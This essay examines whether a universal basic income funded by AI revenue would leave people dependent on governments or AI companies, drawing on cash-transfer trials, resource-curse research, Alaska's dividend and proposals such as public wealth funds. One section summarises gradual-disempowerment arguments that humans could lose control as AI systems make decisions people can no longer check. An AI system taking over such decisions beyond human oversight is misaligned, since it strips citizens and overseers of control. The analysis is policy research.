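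The objection about a single payer also depends on people giving up their wages when they get a basic income. Most recipients in the trials kept working, so they had two sources of income, and neither their employer nor the government could take away both. The objection is much stronger under near-full automation, because most people would have no wages.

### Who can stop the money?

For any income, one can ask who is able to stop it, for what reasons, whether the person can appeal and what else they could live on. These are typical answers for the United States, with a UBI imagined as a federal programme like Social Security, the public pension:

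| Person | Who can stop the money | Grounds | Appeal | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage worker | The employer | Almost any, except those the law forbids, such as race | A court, if the reason was illegal | Other employers |
| Benefit claimant | An official or a computer system | Undeclared earnings, a missed appointment, a missing form | A hearing | Few |
| Pensioner | Congress, or the agency in particular cases | A new law, deportation, prison | A hearing, but not against a new law | Savings and family |
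| Basic-income recipient | Congress, or the agency in particular cases | A new law, moving abroad, failure to prove identity | A hearing, but not against a new law | Wages, if there are jobs |

In the United States, benefit claimants have a stronger formal right of appeal than most workers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1970 that states must offer people on welfare a hearing before cutting off their money, and few American workers have a similar protection against dismissal. Most European countries do require employers to give a valid reason for dismissing someone. But a claimant who loses a benefit has no other welfare state to apply to, whereas a sacked worker can apply to another company. Claimants also face more rules, any of which could become a reason to stop their payments.

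A basic-income recipient is most like a pensioner. Nobody checks whether they looked for work, so officials have few opportunities to punish them. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this mattered for freedom. The Niskanen Center's *Hayek, republican freedom, and the minimum income* explains that he distinguished a command, which subjects one person to another's will, from a general rule, which people can plan around much as they do the weather.

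A general rule can still exclude unpopular people. Ephram Nestor moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal. It also stopped his pension, under a law passed in 1954. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1960 by five votes to four, ruling that paying into the system doesn't give people a contractual right to benefits and that Congress can change them. UBI recipients, who wouldn't have had to pay in, could expect no more protection unless the law said otherwise.

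A basic income therefore reduces the power of individual officials, but the legislature can still cut everyone's payment at once. Pensions have survived largely because pensioners vote, and UBI recipients could also vote to protect their payments. However, *Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes, predicts that governments whose revenue comes from AI will respond less to their citizens.

### What the money did to people's politics

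If people who live on a payment become loyal to whoever provides it, or too nervous to take part in politics, this might show up in their voting. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) looked for such changes in OpenResearch's trial, using repeated surveys, official records of registration and voting, and five rounds of interviews.

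Recipients' political views and behaviour hardly changed. They were no more likely to vote. Americans with higher incomes vote more, but Broockman and colleagues can rule out an effect of the payments as large as that pattern would predict, so much of the pattern is probably due to something other than the money. Party loyalty, trust in government and support for democracy stayed about the same. Recipients didn't become more supportive of cash transfers in general, and some thought other people would misuse them.

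In one exception relevant to dependence, OpenResearch found that recipients became more favourable towards their state's governor, especially in Illinois, though governors had nothing to do with the money. Recipients also felt about 2 points warmer, on a 100-point scale, towards their own and other racial groups. The researchers suspect that people were simply in a better mood. If so, a politician who did provide the money might benefit more. President Trump presumably hoped for such a benefit when he had his name printed on the 2020 stimulus cheques.

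The American trial can't settle that, because nonprofits paid for it and nobody could vote for or against them. In Finland the state paid, and Hirvonen and colleagues found that recipients became more politically active. In the local elections of April 2017, three months after the payments began, turnout was 36% in the comparison group and about 3 percentage points higher among recipients. The rise was 6 to 8 points among people who were neither very likely nor very unlikely to vote, and it persisted in the national election after the trial ended.

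The increase in turnout came from recipients who stayed unemployed. Their income had barely changed, but they no longer had to satisfy the employment service. Recipients who found jobs kept the payment, so they had more money than they would have had without the trial, yet their turnout didn't rise. Money therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase. In surveys, recipients also trusted politicians and institutions more and felt more able to influence what happened. These results are evidence against Mead's view that supervision turns poor people into active citizens.

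The voting records covered only 655 recipients, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 3 points. Finns also trust their government more than most people do, and attach little shame to claiming benefits. Recipients of €560 a month still had good reasons to look for work, so the trial doesn't show how people would behave towards a government that provided their entire income.

### Conditions in the payment system

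A government would almost certainly pay a UBI electronically, and electronic money can carry conditions that banknotes can't. In the Brazilian city of Maricá, people can spend their basic income only locally. South Korea gave most households their pandemic relief in 2020 as card credit that expired at the end of August. Both rules were meant to help shops. Australia introduced a cashless debit card in 2016 to change people's behaviour. In the areas that used it, many claimants received 80% of their benefits on the card, which they couldn't use to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. A new government began to abolish it in 2022.

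A payment with such restrictions isn't a basic income by BIEN's definition, but a government could start with unrestricted payments and add the restrictions later. If it paid people through a special card or a state-run digital currency, it could stop them from buying beer, for example, by changing the software. Enforcing the same rule on cash would require inspectors in shops. Paying people through ordinary bank accounts they choose themselves would make restrictions much harder to add.

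Software can also make mistakes on a large scale. From 2013 to 2015 Michigan used a computer system to look for fraud in unemployment claims. One of its methods was to spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits for the next seven. The system could count this as $500 in each of the 13 weeks and classify the person as having hidden wages while claiming. The state demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized some people's wages and tax refunds. Many had never seen the accusation because it went to an online account they no longer used. When the state reviewed about 22,000 cases the computer had decided alone, it found that 93% involved no fraud. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

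A UBI would avoid that mistake, because the government wouldn't need to know what anyone had earned while receiving it. It would still need to check that each recipient was alive, lived in the country and wasn't claiming twice. These checks can fail too. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, the government began checking the fingerprints of people collecting subsidised food. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the change in a randomised trial covering 15 million people. The checks alone didn't reduce theft from the programme, but people who hadn't already linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits.

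An error of this kind would be an emergency, rather than a nuisance, for someone with no other income. The 1970 ruling on welfare suggests that the government should keep paying until the person has had a hearing. If a dispute over a $1,000 monthly payment took three months, the government would lose at most $3,000 on each person who turned out not to qualify.

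## Would people lose political power if the state no longer needed their work?

A legislature can cut everyone's payment at once, so a basic income is only as secure as the recipients' influence over the legislature. Some writers on AI argue that this influence rests partly on people's work. If they are right, automation would weaken that influence just as people came to rely on the payment.

### Strikes, taxes and emigration

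Governments need people to produce goods, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. People can refuse to do these things, so a government usually has to offer them something in return. Income and payroll taxes supply most US federal revenue, so if half of all workers went on strike, the government would lose something like 40% of its revenue during the strike. If AI companies paid most of the tax and workers paid only 10%, the same strike would reduce revenue by 5%.

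People could no longer put pressure on the government by threatening to emigrate. An engineer who moves abroad today might cost the government $30,000 a year in tax, whereas someone living on a basic income of $12,000 a year would save it that amount by leaving.

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Once AI earns the money, the government has less reason to build schools, and people with no earnings are in a poor position to demand them. Drago and Laine expect these people to rely, at best, on "benevolent charity", and a UBI could be a form of it. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the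 average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people control governments deliberately, by voting, but also indirectly, because governments can't function unless enough people cooperate. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, so he can't mistreat their families too badly. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that if people live on state support instead of paying taxes, they would lose economic influence over the state, while the state would gain it over them.

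The two works disagree about who ends up in control. Drago and Laine mainly fear that the people who own or govern AI will stop caring about everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could lose control too, because politicians and executives who want to keep up with rivals will have to let AI make decisions they can no longer check. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that the public may trust AI decisions more, since they don't seem to involve an official's personal judgement. An AI system that set the level of a basic income each year might look fairer than a parliamentary vote and be harder to challenge.

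They also propose different remedies. Drago and Laine want technology that keeps people productive for as long as possible, and they oppose putting AI under the control of a single authority. Kulveit and colleagues would limit what AI systems may decide and own. They would also tax AI revenue to give people money, though they see danger in depending on the state for it. They regard the limits on AI systems as stopgaps and say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" to prevent the problem.

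*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios like these for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That is a strong assumption, because people who see themselves losing influence have reason to interrupt AI's progress. American screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. Dockworkers on the east coast won protection against full automation in a contract they ratified in 2025. But both groups won these terms because employers still needed their work.

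### What oil did to governments

A *rentier state* is a state funded mainly by resource income or similar revenue, not by taxes on its people's work. Such states are the nearest thing to a test of the argument. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil and mineral wealth tends to make them less democratic. Ross considers several possible reasons:

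- **Taxes.** People who pay little or no tax may ask fewer questions about how the government spends its money.
- **Spending.** Rulers can use oil money to buy off people who might otherwise demand a say.
- **Repression.** They can also spend it on police and soldiers.
- **Social change.** Growth from oil may not bring the education and new kinds of work that tend to come before democracy.

The first reason is the most relevant to a basic income, and the most disputed. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy. A later experiment suggests that being taxed does make people somewhat more demanding. The economist Jonathan Weigel studied a campaign in the Congolese city of Kananga that began collecting property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods became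 about 5 percentage points more likely to attend public meetings or submit an assessment of the government.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) is the best-known challenge to the link between oil and dictatorship. Because countries with oil might be undemocratic for other reasons, Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

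Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that the answer depends on the period. As late as 1949, only four countries produced a significant amount of oil, so most of the two centuries of data provide little evidence. A handful of foreign companies also kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often as the larger producers. Many oil countries became more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but other countries democratised further and faster.

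Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but his reply is convincing because it uses the critics' data and explains their result. Sceptics still argue that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa account for much of the pattern. Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars haven't agreed on whether a general curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

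Oil began to hold back democracy when governments started receiving the money from it, and a large tax on AI to fund a UBI would give governments money in much the same way.

However, most of this evidence concerns countries that were already dictatorships. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that studies of existing democracies conflict. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few suggest that it helps only rich democracies with strong institutions. Masi and Ricciuti found that the effect of discovering oil differs from country to country. Drago and Laine cite them as showing that most countries became less democratic after the discovery, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

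A good start does not guarantee that democracy will last. Venezuela had elected governments for four decades while living on oil, and then lost its democracy. Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, is a more hopeful case so far. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed the country's politics as the theory predicts, although a few years is a short test.

### Norway and the Gulf

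Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. It had been a stable, independent democracy since 1905, and it already had competent officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

But Norway's government still needs its people. If oil supplies 30% of its revenue, much of the other 70% is tax on what Norwegians earn and spend. Norway therefore shows that a good government can manage a windfall without becoming corrupt, but its government hasn't had to do without its workers.

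The small, rich Gulf monarchies come closer to not needing their citizens' work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do nearly all the private-sector work, and the government can deport them. To a ruler, this workforce is a little like AI because it produces the output and has no vote. Citizens pay no income tax and receive free healthcare and, often, undemanding government jobs, but they can't replace their government.

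Kuwait is the most worrying of these countries because its citizens had more power to lose. Its elected parliament was the strongest in the Gulf and could question and remove ministers. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens kept their salaries and benefits. But the monarchies had never been full democracies, so they are better evidence that oil lets rulers refuse to share power than that it takes power away from voters.

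In making this comparison, *Position*, the paper on token taxes, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Drago and Laine quote a more careful comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had one autocrat in charge from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

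Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south and needed to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot plots early and fight rebels with drones. They also point out that a ruler who shares money out of fear can stop once the danger passes.

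### Did workers and soldiers win the vote?

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers had to bargain with their subjects to get taxes and soldiers. Several extensions of the vote fit this account. A general strike in Belgium in 1893 pushed parliament into giving every man a vote, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting many who could not vote. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

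Other cases don't fit the idea that people gain political power when the state needs their work. Belgian workers struck again in 1902, this time for equal votes, and lost, although the economy needed them as much as before. Britain's 1918 law gave the vote only to women aged 30 and over, so it left out many of the women who had made shells during the war. Prussia conscripted its men for a century while giving the rich far more voting power than the poor.

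Those who need people's work may also take away their freedom to secure it. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's population, scarce labour helped peasants in England win better terms, but landowners in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom to keep peasants from leaving. Workers have leverage only if they can refuse to work, and usually only if they can do so together.

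Governments may have shared political power as much out of fear of revolution as out of a need for workers. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the 19th century mainly to prevent revolution. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan similarly found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience, although Kulveit and colleagues cite her when presenting public schools as a response to the state's need for capable citizens. People don't need jobs to cause unrest, so automating offices and factories would leave that ability intact, but automating the police and army would weaken it.

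The history of welfare gives a more direct reason for concern. Until 1918, Britain barred people who received poor relief from voting in parliamentary elections, and some American states still had similar rules in the 1930s. Lawmakers feared that people who lived on public money would sell their votes or use them to demand more. A UBI would make such a rule much harder to pass, because everyone would receive the payment.

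### Voters who don't work

The simplest reply to this argument is that even if AI produced everything, each person would still have one vote and politicians would still compete for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers a corporate form for AI agents, gives this reply to the charge that AI-run companies would gradually push people aside.

Retired people are good evidence for this reply. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. In July 2024 Britain's new government took a winter heating payment away from around ten million pensioners. Less than a year later, after a public outcry and bad local election results, it gave the payment back to most of them, even though few could have gone on strike.

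Pensioners have advantages that a whole population on a basic income would lack. Many have homes and savings, and most can say that they paid in for decades. Working people, who have parents and expect to grow old, also support them. But pensioners' main advantage is that elections still decide who governs. In Venezuela, where elections no longer decide this, inflation reduced the state pension to a few dollars a month and pensioners' protests didn't restore it.

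The worry is strongest about whether a government that loses an election would leave office. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed the soldiers, many of whom followed their orders reluctantly, and enough members reached the chamber to vote the decree down. The Constitutional Court later said this was partly thanks to the citizens' resistance and the soldiers' reluctance. Machines that followed the president's orders might have kept the members out. Courts are vulnerable too, because a judge can order a government to resume payments but depends on officials to carry out the order.

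People who don't work still have some power because they can vote, but elections themselves may depend on human cooperation. That concern is more about who controls the police and army than about who earns a wage. A country could in principle automate its offices and still require human soldiers, or give parliament and the courts some control over automated soldiers.

People also need to organise between elections. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that people who earn less will fund fewer independent newspapers, think tanks and universities, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account. A basic income would partly reverse this. If 50 million Americans each spent $5 of it a month on news or campaigns, they would raise $3 billion a year. Unions would still suffer, because they organise people through their workplaces and their strongest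 weapon is the strike.

People without jobs would at least have time for politics, and AI could help them use it. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that software agents could draft policy proposals and run campaigns for grassroots groups, which now struggle to afford the staff. It also warns that wealthy people could buy better agents. The remaining worry is that the political gap between rich and poor would widen, even if the public could still organise.

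### Competition between countries

Even voters who keep control of their government might feel they can't afford a generous payment. Drago and Laine think a country that taxes AI to fund a UBI could fall behind rivals that don't. They rely on a model by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, in which countries can't freely choose how to treat their people because countries with weak economies and armies lose out to stronger ones.

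Suppose a free society scores 10 for strength and a repressive one scores 7, and a country needs to be within 3 points of the strongest to survive. Both survive. If a new technology raises the repressive society to 15 and the free one to only 11, the free one no longer survives, although it is stronger and richer than before. In an ancient example from Drago and Laine, bronze was scarce, so small groups of warriors who had it could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power became less concentrated.

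A UBI of $1,000 a month for American adults would cost 11% of GDP, more than three times what the country spends on defence. A rival country that put the same money into chips and weapons could gain an advantage. But rich countries already spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions, mostly for people who no longer work or fight, and competition hasn't forced them to stop.

Very fast growth would make a generous country fall behind more quickly. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 27%, because it consumed more and invested less, the second would be about a fifth smaller than the first after ten years. That would put the second country at a disadvantage, but alliances or nuclear weapons could still protect it. The model gives good reason to expect pressure on the payment, but it doesn't show that every country would have to give it up.

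### Losing power through automation or through the payment

If AI took over most work, people who refused a basic income to avoid depending on the state would not regain their old influence, because refusing it would not make employers or tax collectors need them any more.

| | The economy needs people's work | AI does nearly all the work |
|---|---|---|
| **No basic income** | Wages and the power to strike | Neither wages nor the power to strike |
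| **Basic income** | Wages, the power to strike and money to live on during a strike | Money to live on, but no power to strike |

While employers still need workers, a basic income gives those workers more leverage, because the payments continue however long they strike. Once automation ends that need, people can no longer gain leverage by striking, but a basic income still covers their food, rent and travel to demonstrations.

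The payment itself could still weaken people, because a government can threaten to stop it. This is the influence over people that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. The threat would be serious for someone with no other income, but a person who gets nothing is hardly safer, and one who has to ask an official or a charity for help is easier to single out.

A government could also use cash to discourage protest. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia's king promised around $130 billion for jobs, housing and benefits. Protests there stayed small, partly because of the police. But Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, and free basic food for more than a year, and that November protesters stormed its parliament building and the prime minister resigned. In Finland's basic income trial, recipients became more likely to vote. Money doesn't reliably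 make people passive, at least when they already have political rights and believe they can use them.

The stronger objection is that people might use up their bargaining power to get the payment. Workers have more of that power before automation than they will have afterwards, which is why *Position* argues for passing a token tax now. If they win only a monthly payment, the next legislature could repeal it when they can no longer strike. They could instead demand shares in what AI earns, limits on automated policing, or a constitutional guarantee that makes the payment hard to cut.

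## Who should pay: a government, an AI company or a fund that citizens own?

Whether Congress, OpenAI or a public fund pays a basic income affects who can stop the money and what recipients could do about it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks plans for sharing AI's gains by how much control people get over the companies and machines that produce the income. A UBI gives them little, because they can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A public wealth fund gives them more, because it also makes the state a shareholder. Shares that people own themselves give them more still, because the dividends don't pass through the state.

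| Payer | Who controls the money | Who can stop it | If an AI company fails or moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, from taxes | The legislature | The legislature | The government loses some or all of that company's tax |
| AI company | The company | The company | Failure ends the payments, and a move could too |
| Public wealth fund | Managers, under rules that the legislature sets | Usually the legislature | Failure makes the shares worthless, but a move doesn't end ownership |
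| Shares that each person owns | The owner, within limits | The company's board, by paying no dividend | The same as for a fund |

### A slice of GPT-7

Sam Altman helped to fund OpenResearch's cash trial, but in May 2026 he said he no longer believed in a UBI "as much as I once did", the writer Nicolle Weeks reports. He now prefers collective ownership of computing power, company shares or something similar. He had already described the computing version, *universal basic compute*, on a podcast. Each person would get a share of the capacity that runs a future model such as GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. He argues that a share in AI could grow as the technology improves, while a fixed cash payment would not.

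Whether the slice would grow depends on what people own. Suppose each person gets 100 million tokens a month, which they can sell for $1,000 at a market price of $10 per million. If token prices fall two-hundredfold in a year, which is Dave Friedman's estimate of the recent rate, the same tokens sell for $5. The owner can still use them for as much tutoring as before, but selling them would pay for almost none of the rent.

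Time on a chip would probably hold its value better than tokens, because better software gets more work out of the same chip. But chips need electricity and wear out. If an hour on a chip rents for $3 and costs $1 to provide, the owner makes $2. If newer chips push the rent down to $1.50, the owner makes 50 cents, so halving the rent cuts the owner's income by three quarters. The owner also has to pay for a replacement eventually or end up with nothing.

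The third possibility is a fixed fraction of all capacity, including whatever the company adds later. This avoids both problems, but to give every American adult $12,000 a year, that share would have to earn $3.24 trillion after costs. Most people couldn't use $1,000 of computing a month, so they would sell it, mainly to businesses. Millions of people selling at once would lower the price.

In all three versions, people would probably hold a licence from the AI company instead of owning a machine. The company could suspend their accounts, restrict resale or move its best model to a more expensive service. Altman is right that a share could outgrow a fixed payment, particularly if chips are the scarce input, as in Growiec and colleagues' model. But a share would be a risky main income for people who have lost their wages.

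### Tokens from World

World, a project Altman co-founded as Worldcoin, already gives people something like a company-run payment. A device called the Orb scans a person's eyes to check that they are human and haven't signed up before. They can then claim grants of World's cryptocurrency. When the currency launched in July 2023, many new users got 25 tokens, worth about $50. The value of 25 tokens rose to almost $300 in March 2024, then fell below $25 within about a year.

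The tokens give their holders no share of OpenAI's profits and are worth only what other people will pay for them, so World hasn't tested whether AI revenue can support a payment. Governments can also easily interrupt such a payment. Kenya suspended World's sign-ups in August 2023 over concerns about personal data. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop scanning people.

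### A promise to share enormous profits

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested a contract in which AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The companies would sign while such profits still looked unlikely and the promise was cheap. The share they owe would rise in steps, like an income tax:

| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Share donated |
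|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion a year, just under 10% of its profit, or $49 each for roughly 10 billion people. O'Keefe and colleagues call the rates preliminary. Several companies could owe money at once, but at these rates the clause would fund a basic income only if AI companies earned a very large share of world output.

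A company might sign because it expects to pay little. If the company in the example has a 1% chance of such profits, the promise costs it about $650 million in today's terms, roughly one and a half times what the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled companies racing to build powerful AI. They found that signing often benefits the companies, and that more dangerous races lead companies to sign more often. But the companies have to believe that their rivals will keep the promise too.

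A company's promise to share profits above a threshold would be hard to keep in force. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova thinks the original clause is probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay below the threshold. They can also renegotiate. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with a stake of about 26% for the nonprofit. That stake is worth more than the old promise if OpenAI does moderately well, but less if profits grow so large that nearly all of them would have exceeded the cap. Under near-full automation, a basic income would have to be funded from profits that large.

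Yelizarova works for the Windfall Trust, which wants to build a fund in which everyone on earth has a share. The fund would pay the poorest people first and gradually raise a minimum income for the world. It could reach people in countries with no AI companies to tax, but it doesn't exist yet, and for now the trust studies and promotes the idea. The project began at the Future of Life Institute, whose page *The Windfall Trust* describes the plan, and became a separate nonprofit. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 research grants, including one to the trust.

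### When the payer also sends the bill

There is a reasonable case for AI companies to contribute directly, because they can start paying without waiting for a majority in Congress and can pay people abroad, whom a national UBI normally doesn't cover. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says that sharing the gains widely is the central economic challenge and denies that the company is seeking job displacement. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its own ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to challenge them.

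A company that pays people's income could also sell them tutoring, medical advice and software. If it pays someone $200 a month and they spend $100 on its services, a 30% price rise takes back $30 without reducing the payment. George Pullman's workers had a similar problem. When orders for railway carriages fell in 1893, he cut their wages by about a quarter but didn't lower the rent on the houses they leased from him, which led to a national strike in 1894. Someone who only receives a payment can't strike, because they have no work to withhold.

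The payer would also have strong political influence. OpenAI lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial*. Such lobbying would be more effective if the company could warn voters that a new rule would reduce their monthly payment. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, worries that payments could win public acceptance of disruption while ownership stays concentrated.

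If the company went bankrupt, a court would use its assets to repay secured lenders first. Recipients with a written contract might get a small part of what it owed them, while those receiving a voluntary payment would get nothing. Bankruptcy is a serious risk while leading AI companies are losing money. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a government stake partly as insurance against unprofitability, regulation and Chinese competition.

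People living on a company's payment would also have no vote on these decisions. They could complain, but they couldn't switch to a competitor as customers can, or vote out the board as shareholders can.

### How large would a public wealth fund have to be?

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would own shares in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the company left open how the fund would be financed. Altman had earlier suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own about 22% of those companies after ten years and 40% after twenty.

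A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year needs $300,000 per adult to pay $12,000. For 269.8 million American adults, that is $81 trillion, or about 2.7 times the country's annual GDP. The current proposals are much smaller:

| Fund | Value | Yearly payment per US adult at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 5% of every company in Bernie Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $104 |
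| A fund the size of Norway's | $1.8 trillion | $267 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $1,038 |
| Enough for $12,000 | $81 trillion | $12,000 |

The first row describes an actual proposal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wants every leading American AI developer to contribute a 5% stake to a fund modelled on Alaska's. The talks were still preliminary in July 2026. Sanders's bill would take half the shares of any AI company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he supports public ownership but not at 50%.

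*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, promises a 5% dividend that could pay everyone in America just over $1,000 a year. It says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money it had spent, but if the shares halved in value, the dividend would fall to about $500. Many AI companies also pay shareholders little or no dividend, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise much of the cash. OpenAI's version of the fund would be somewhat safer because it would also own other kinds of companies, but Futurism still objects that it ties people's wellbeing to the technology industry's booms and busts.

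In *How do we pay for universal basic income?*, Scott Santens proposes that large companies issue new shares to the public every year, worth 1.5% of each company's value. He estimates that this would provide about $365 a month for each citizen and permanent resident, including children, and no fund would have to be built up first. Existing shareholders, including people with pensions, would pay for it because each of their shares would be a smaller part of the company. His figures imply that the companies are worth $96 trillion, so a fund of $81 trillion would have to own about 84% of them.

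### Could the companies leave, and would the state still regulate them?

A company may escape a tax by moving abroad, but a fund that owns its shares would still receive dividends, as Trammell and Ho point out. The difficulty is getting the shares. Critics of Sanders's plan told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies offshore. The bill has rules against this, which apply if a company's managers stay in the United States or most of its shareholders remain the same, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. They wouldn't stop a founder from starting the next company in another country. A company approaching $200 million in sales would also have a strong reason to stop growing or split up, because it would lose half its shares if it passed that threshold.

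Oil funds don't have this problem, since nobody can move an oilfield. Cameron (2026) argues more broadly in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too unlike the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds.

A government that owns part of an AI company also gains when the company sells more. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of a model. Sanders would address this by giving the shares to a seven-member commission that could vote against harmful decisions. At most four members could come from one party, but the president would nominate them.

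Governments have a conflict of interest when they regulate an industry that brings them money, but they sometimes restrict it anyway. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* notes that Britain promotes electric cars although it taxes petrol, and that many governments restrict smoking although they tax cigarettes. A UBI funded by taxes on AI would create much the same conflict.

### Alaska's dividend after 2016

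A dividend from a public fund can be cut when the state runs short of money, as Alaska's was in 2016. Since 1976, the state's constitution has barred lawmakers from spending the fund's principal, which can only be invested, but it doesn't protect the dividend. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. Each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050, and a family of four lost about $4,100.

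State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law required the full payment. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The state's constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, and the court found that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The dividend therefore has to compete with schools and roads in each year's budget, and the governor can veto it.

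In 2018 Alaska's legislators limited how much the state could take from its Permanent Fund each year to roughly 5% of the fund's average value. They didn't decide how to divide that money between dividends and public services, and have argued about it ever since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising a full dividend, then cut the state university's funding so deeply that opponents began a campaign to remove him from office. The dividend was $992 in 2020, $3,284 in 2022 (including a one-off energy payment) and $1,000 in 2025.

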